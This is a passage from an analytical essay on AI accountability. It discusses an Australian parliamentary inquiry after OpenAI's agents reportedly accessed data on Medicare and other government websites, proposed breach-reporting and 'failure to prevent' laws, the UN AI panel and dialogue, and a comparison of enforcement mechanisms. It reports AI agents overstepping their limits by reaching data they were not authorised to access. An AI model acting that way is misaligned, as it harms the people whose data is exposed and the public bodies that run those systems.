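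An Australian parliamentary committee can normally order a person in the country to give evidence or hand over documents, and parliament can punish a refusal as contempt. In practice, such an order cannot be enforced against someone who stays in California. Misleading a committee is also contempt, so Kwon was obliged not to mislead it once he started to answer. But the committee could not fine OpenAI for the breach or order it to change how it trains its models.

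The hearing still produced an account. Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. That is a poor excuse for a four-week delay, though it might justify one of a few days. OpenAI could have sent a short warning and filled in the details later, as Kwon himself now recommends. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that agents had accessed data within at least five federal and state government websites, and that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without the company's email.

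That last admission creates a problem for any future law, because a fine for the breach itself could discourage a company from reporting it. Suppose the fine is $20 million and outsiders have a 10 percent chance of discovering a hidden breach. Reporting costs $20 million, while hiding has an expected cost of only $2 million. The penalty for concealment would have to add more than $180 million to make reporting cheaper. If a company that reports in time pays only $2 million, any extra penalty for concealment is enough. There is therefore a good case for leniency towards prompt reports. The Australian scheme is expected to include it, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, though this comes from a news aggregator and not from a published rule.

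OpenAI has faced no known legal penalty in Australia. HeadTopics reports that the federal police told a parliamentary inquiry they had not started an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. When a journalist asked Prime Minister Anthony Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents. According to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, they acknowledged that the decision to notify was still their own.

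The government had ordered a rapid review, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations. It plans an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a further suggestion for a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the break-in, which is a sensible change when software carried it out. The offence's reach would depend largely on what courts accept as reasonable steps.

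The government is also considering a duty to publish safety frameworks, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which cites the Guardian. None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation on incident reports is only for officials to consider such a duty, with no start date. The government intends to introduce its AI bill in 2027.

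The inquiry partly meets Bovens's definition of accountability. OpenAI explained itself to a forum that could question and judge it, and the bad publicity was an informal consequence, which his definition allows. But the company could have refused most of this, and it probably sent Kwon in large part because it was interested in the Australian market and in the laws that parliament was about to write. A small country that OpenAI could safely ignore might have received only the email.

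Parliament had more success getting information from its own government. After a request from Senator Fatima Payman, the minister released messages showing that officials had worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to. Australians can read the review's recommendations but not all of the reasoning behind them, because the government has not published the full review. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason.

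### The United Nations panel and dialogue

Australia could get a senior executive to visit in person. Many states have less bargaining power, and the United Nations is the obvious place for them to complain about a foreign developer. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two AI bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The panel has 40 experts from different regions, who serve as individuals, not as delegates of their governments. Every year they are to summarise the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities without telling governments what to do. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over the objection of the United States, where several of the leading developers are based. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting where all UN member states can discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil-society groups. The first took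 place in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in 2027.

Neither body can demand a document from a developer, set a binding standard or impose a fine. Like the General Assembly, they have nearly universal membership but almost no capacity, which is a defect by Eriksen and Sending's definition. A delegate from Kenya could use the Dialogue to report that a model gives wrong doses in Swahili, and the developer's representative could listen without agreeing to do anything.

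However, scientific findings can acquire legal force later. The UN's climate panel also has no power over anyone, but in 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands relied on its reports when it ordered the Dutch government to cut emissions to at least 25 percent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. A court or regulator might one day use the AI panel's reports similarly to decide what a careful developer should have known. The panel would then have the kind of connection to public institutions that Kingsbury describes.

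The AI panel has less access to evidence than its climate counterpart. Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide without an oil company's permission, but much of the evidence about unreleased models is inside a few companies. If those companies share only what suits them, the panel's reports will have the same gaps as the companies' own publications. National laws that require developers to disclose incidents would help the panel too, if officials pass the information on.

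### The three marks

**Universality.** A law covers every developer that meets its conditions and does business in its territory, including those that never signed a voluntary commitment. It also applies much the same rules to them, although SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their main duties only on large companies. Standing is much weaker, because these laws mostly let officials demand an account. An injured person can at best file a report or a complaint, and someone in a country without such a law has even fewer options. The UN bodies are open to nearly every state but do not bind any developer.

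Laws are stronger than the other mechanisms on **enforceability**, but the laws themselves differ widely. The Commission can demand access to a model and impose a fine large enough to matter even to a very rich company. California and New York can impose only much smaller fines. Australia could ask OpenAI for an explanation but has not penalised it, and the UN has no means of doing so.

**Public visibility.** California requires developers to publish their frameworks and explain important changes to them, while in the EU most technical evidence stays with officials. Anyone could follow the Australian hearing, but the public learned of the breach only in late September, about three months after it happened. Until then, OpenAI and later a few officials decided what the public would know.
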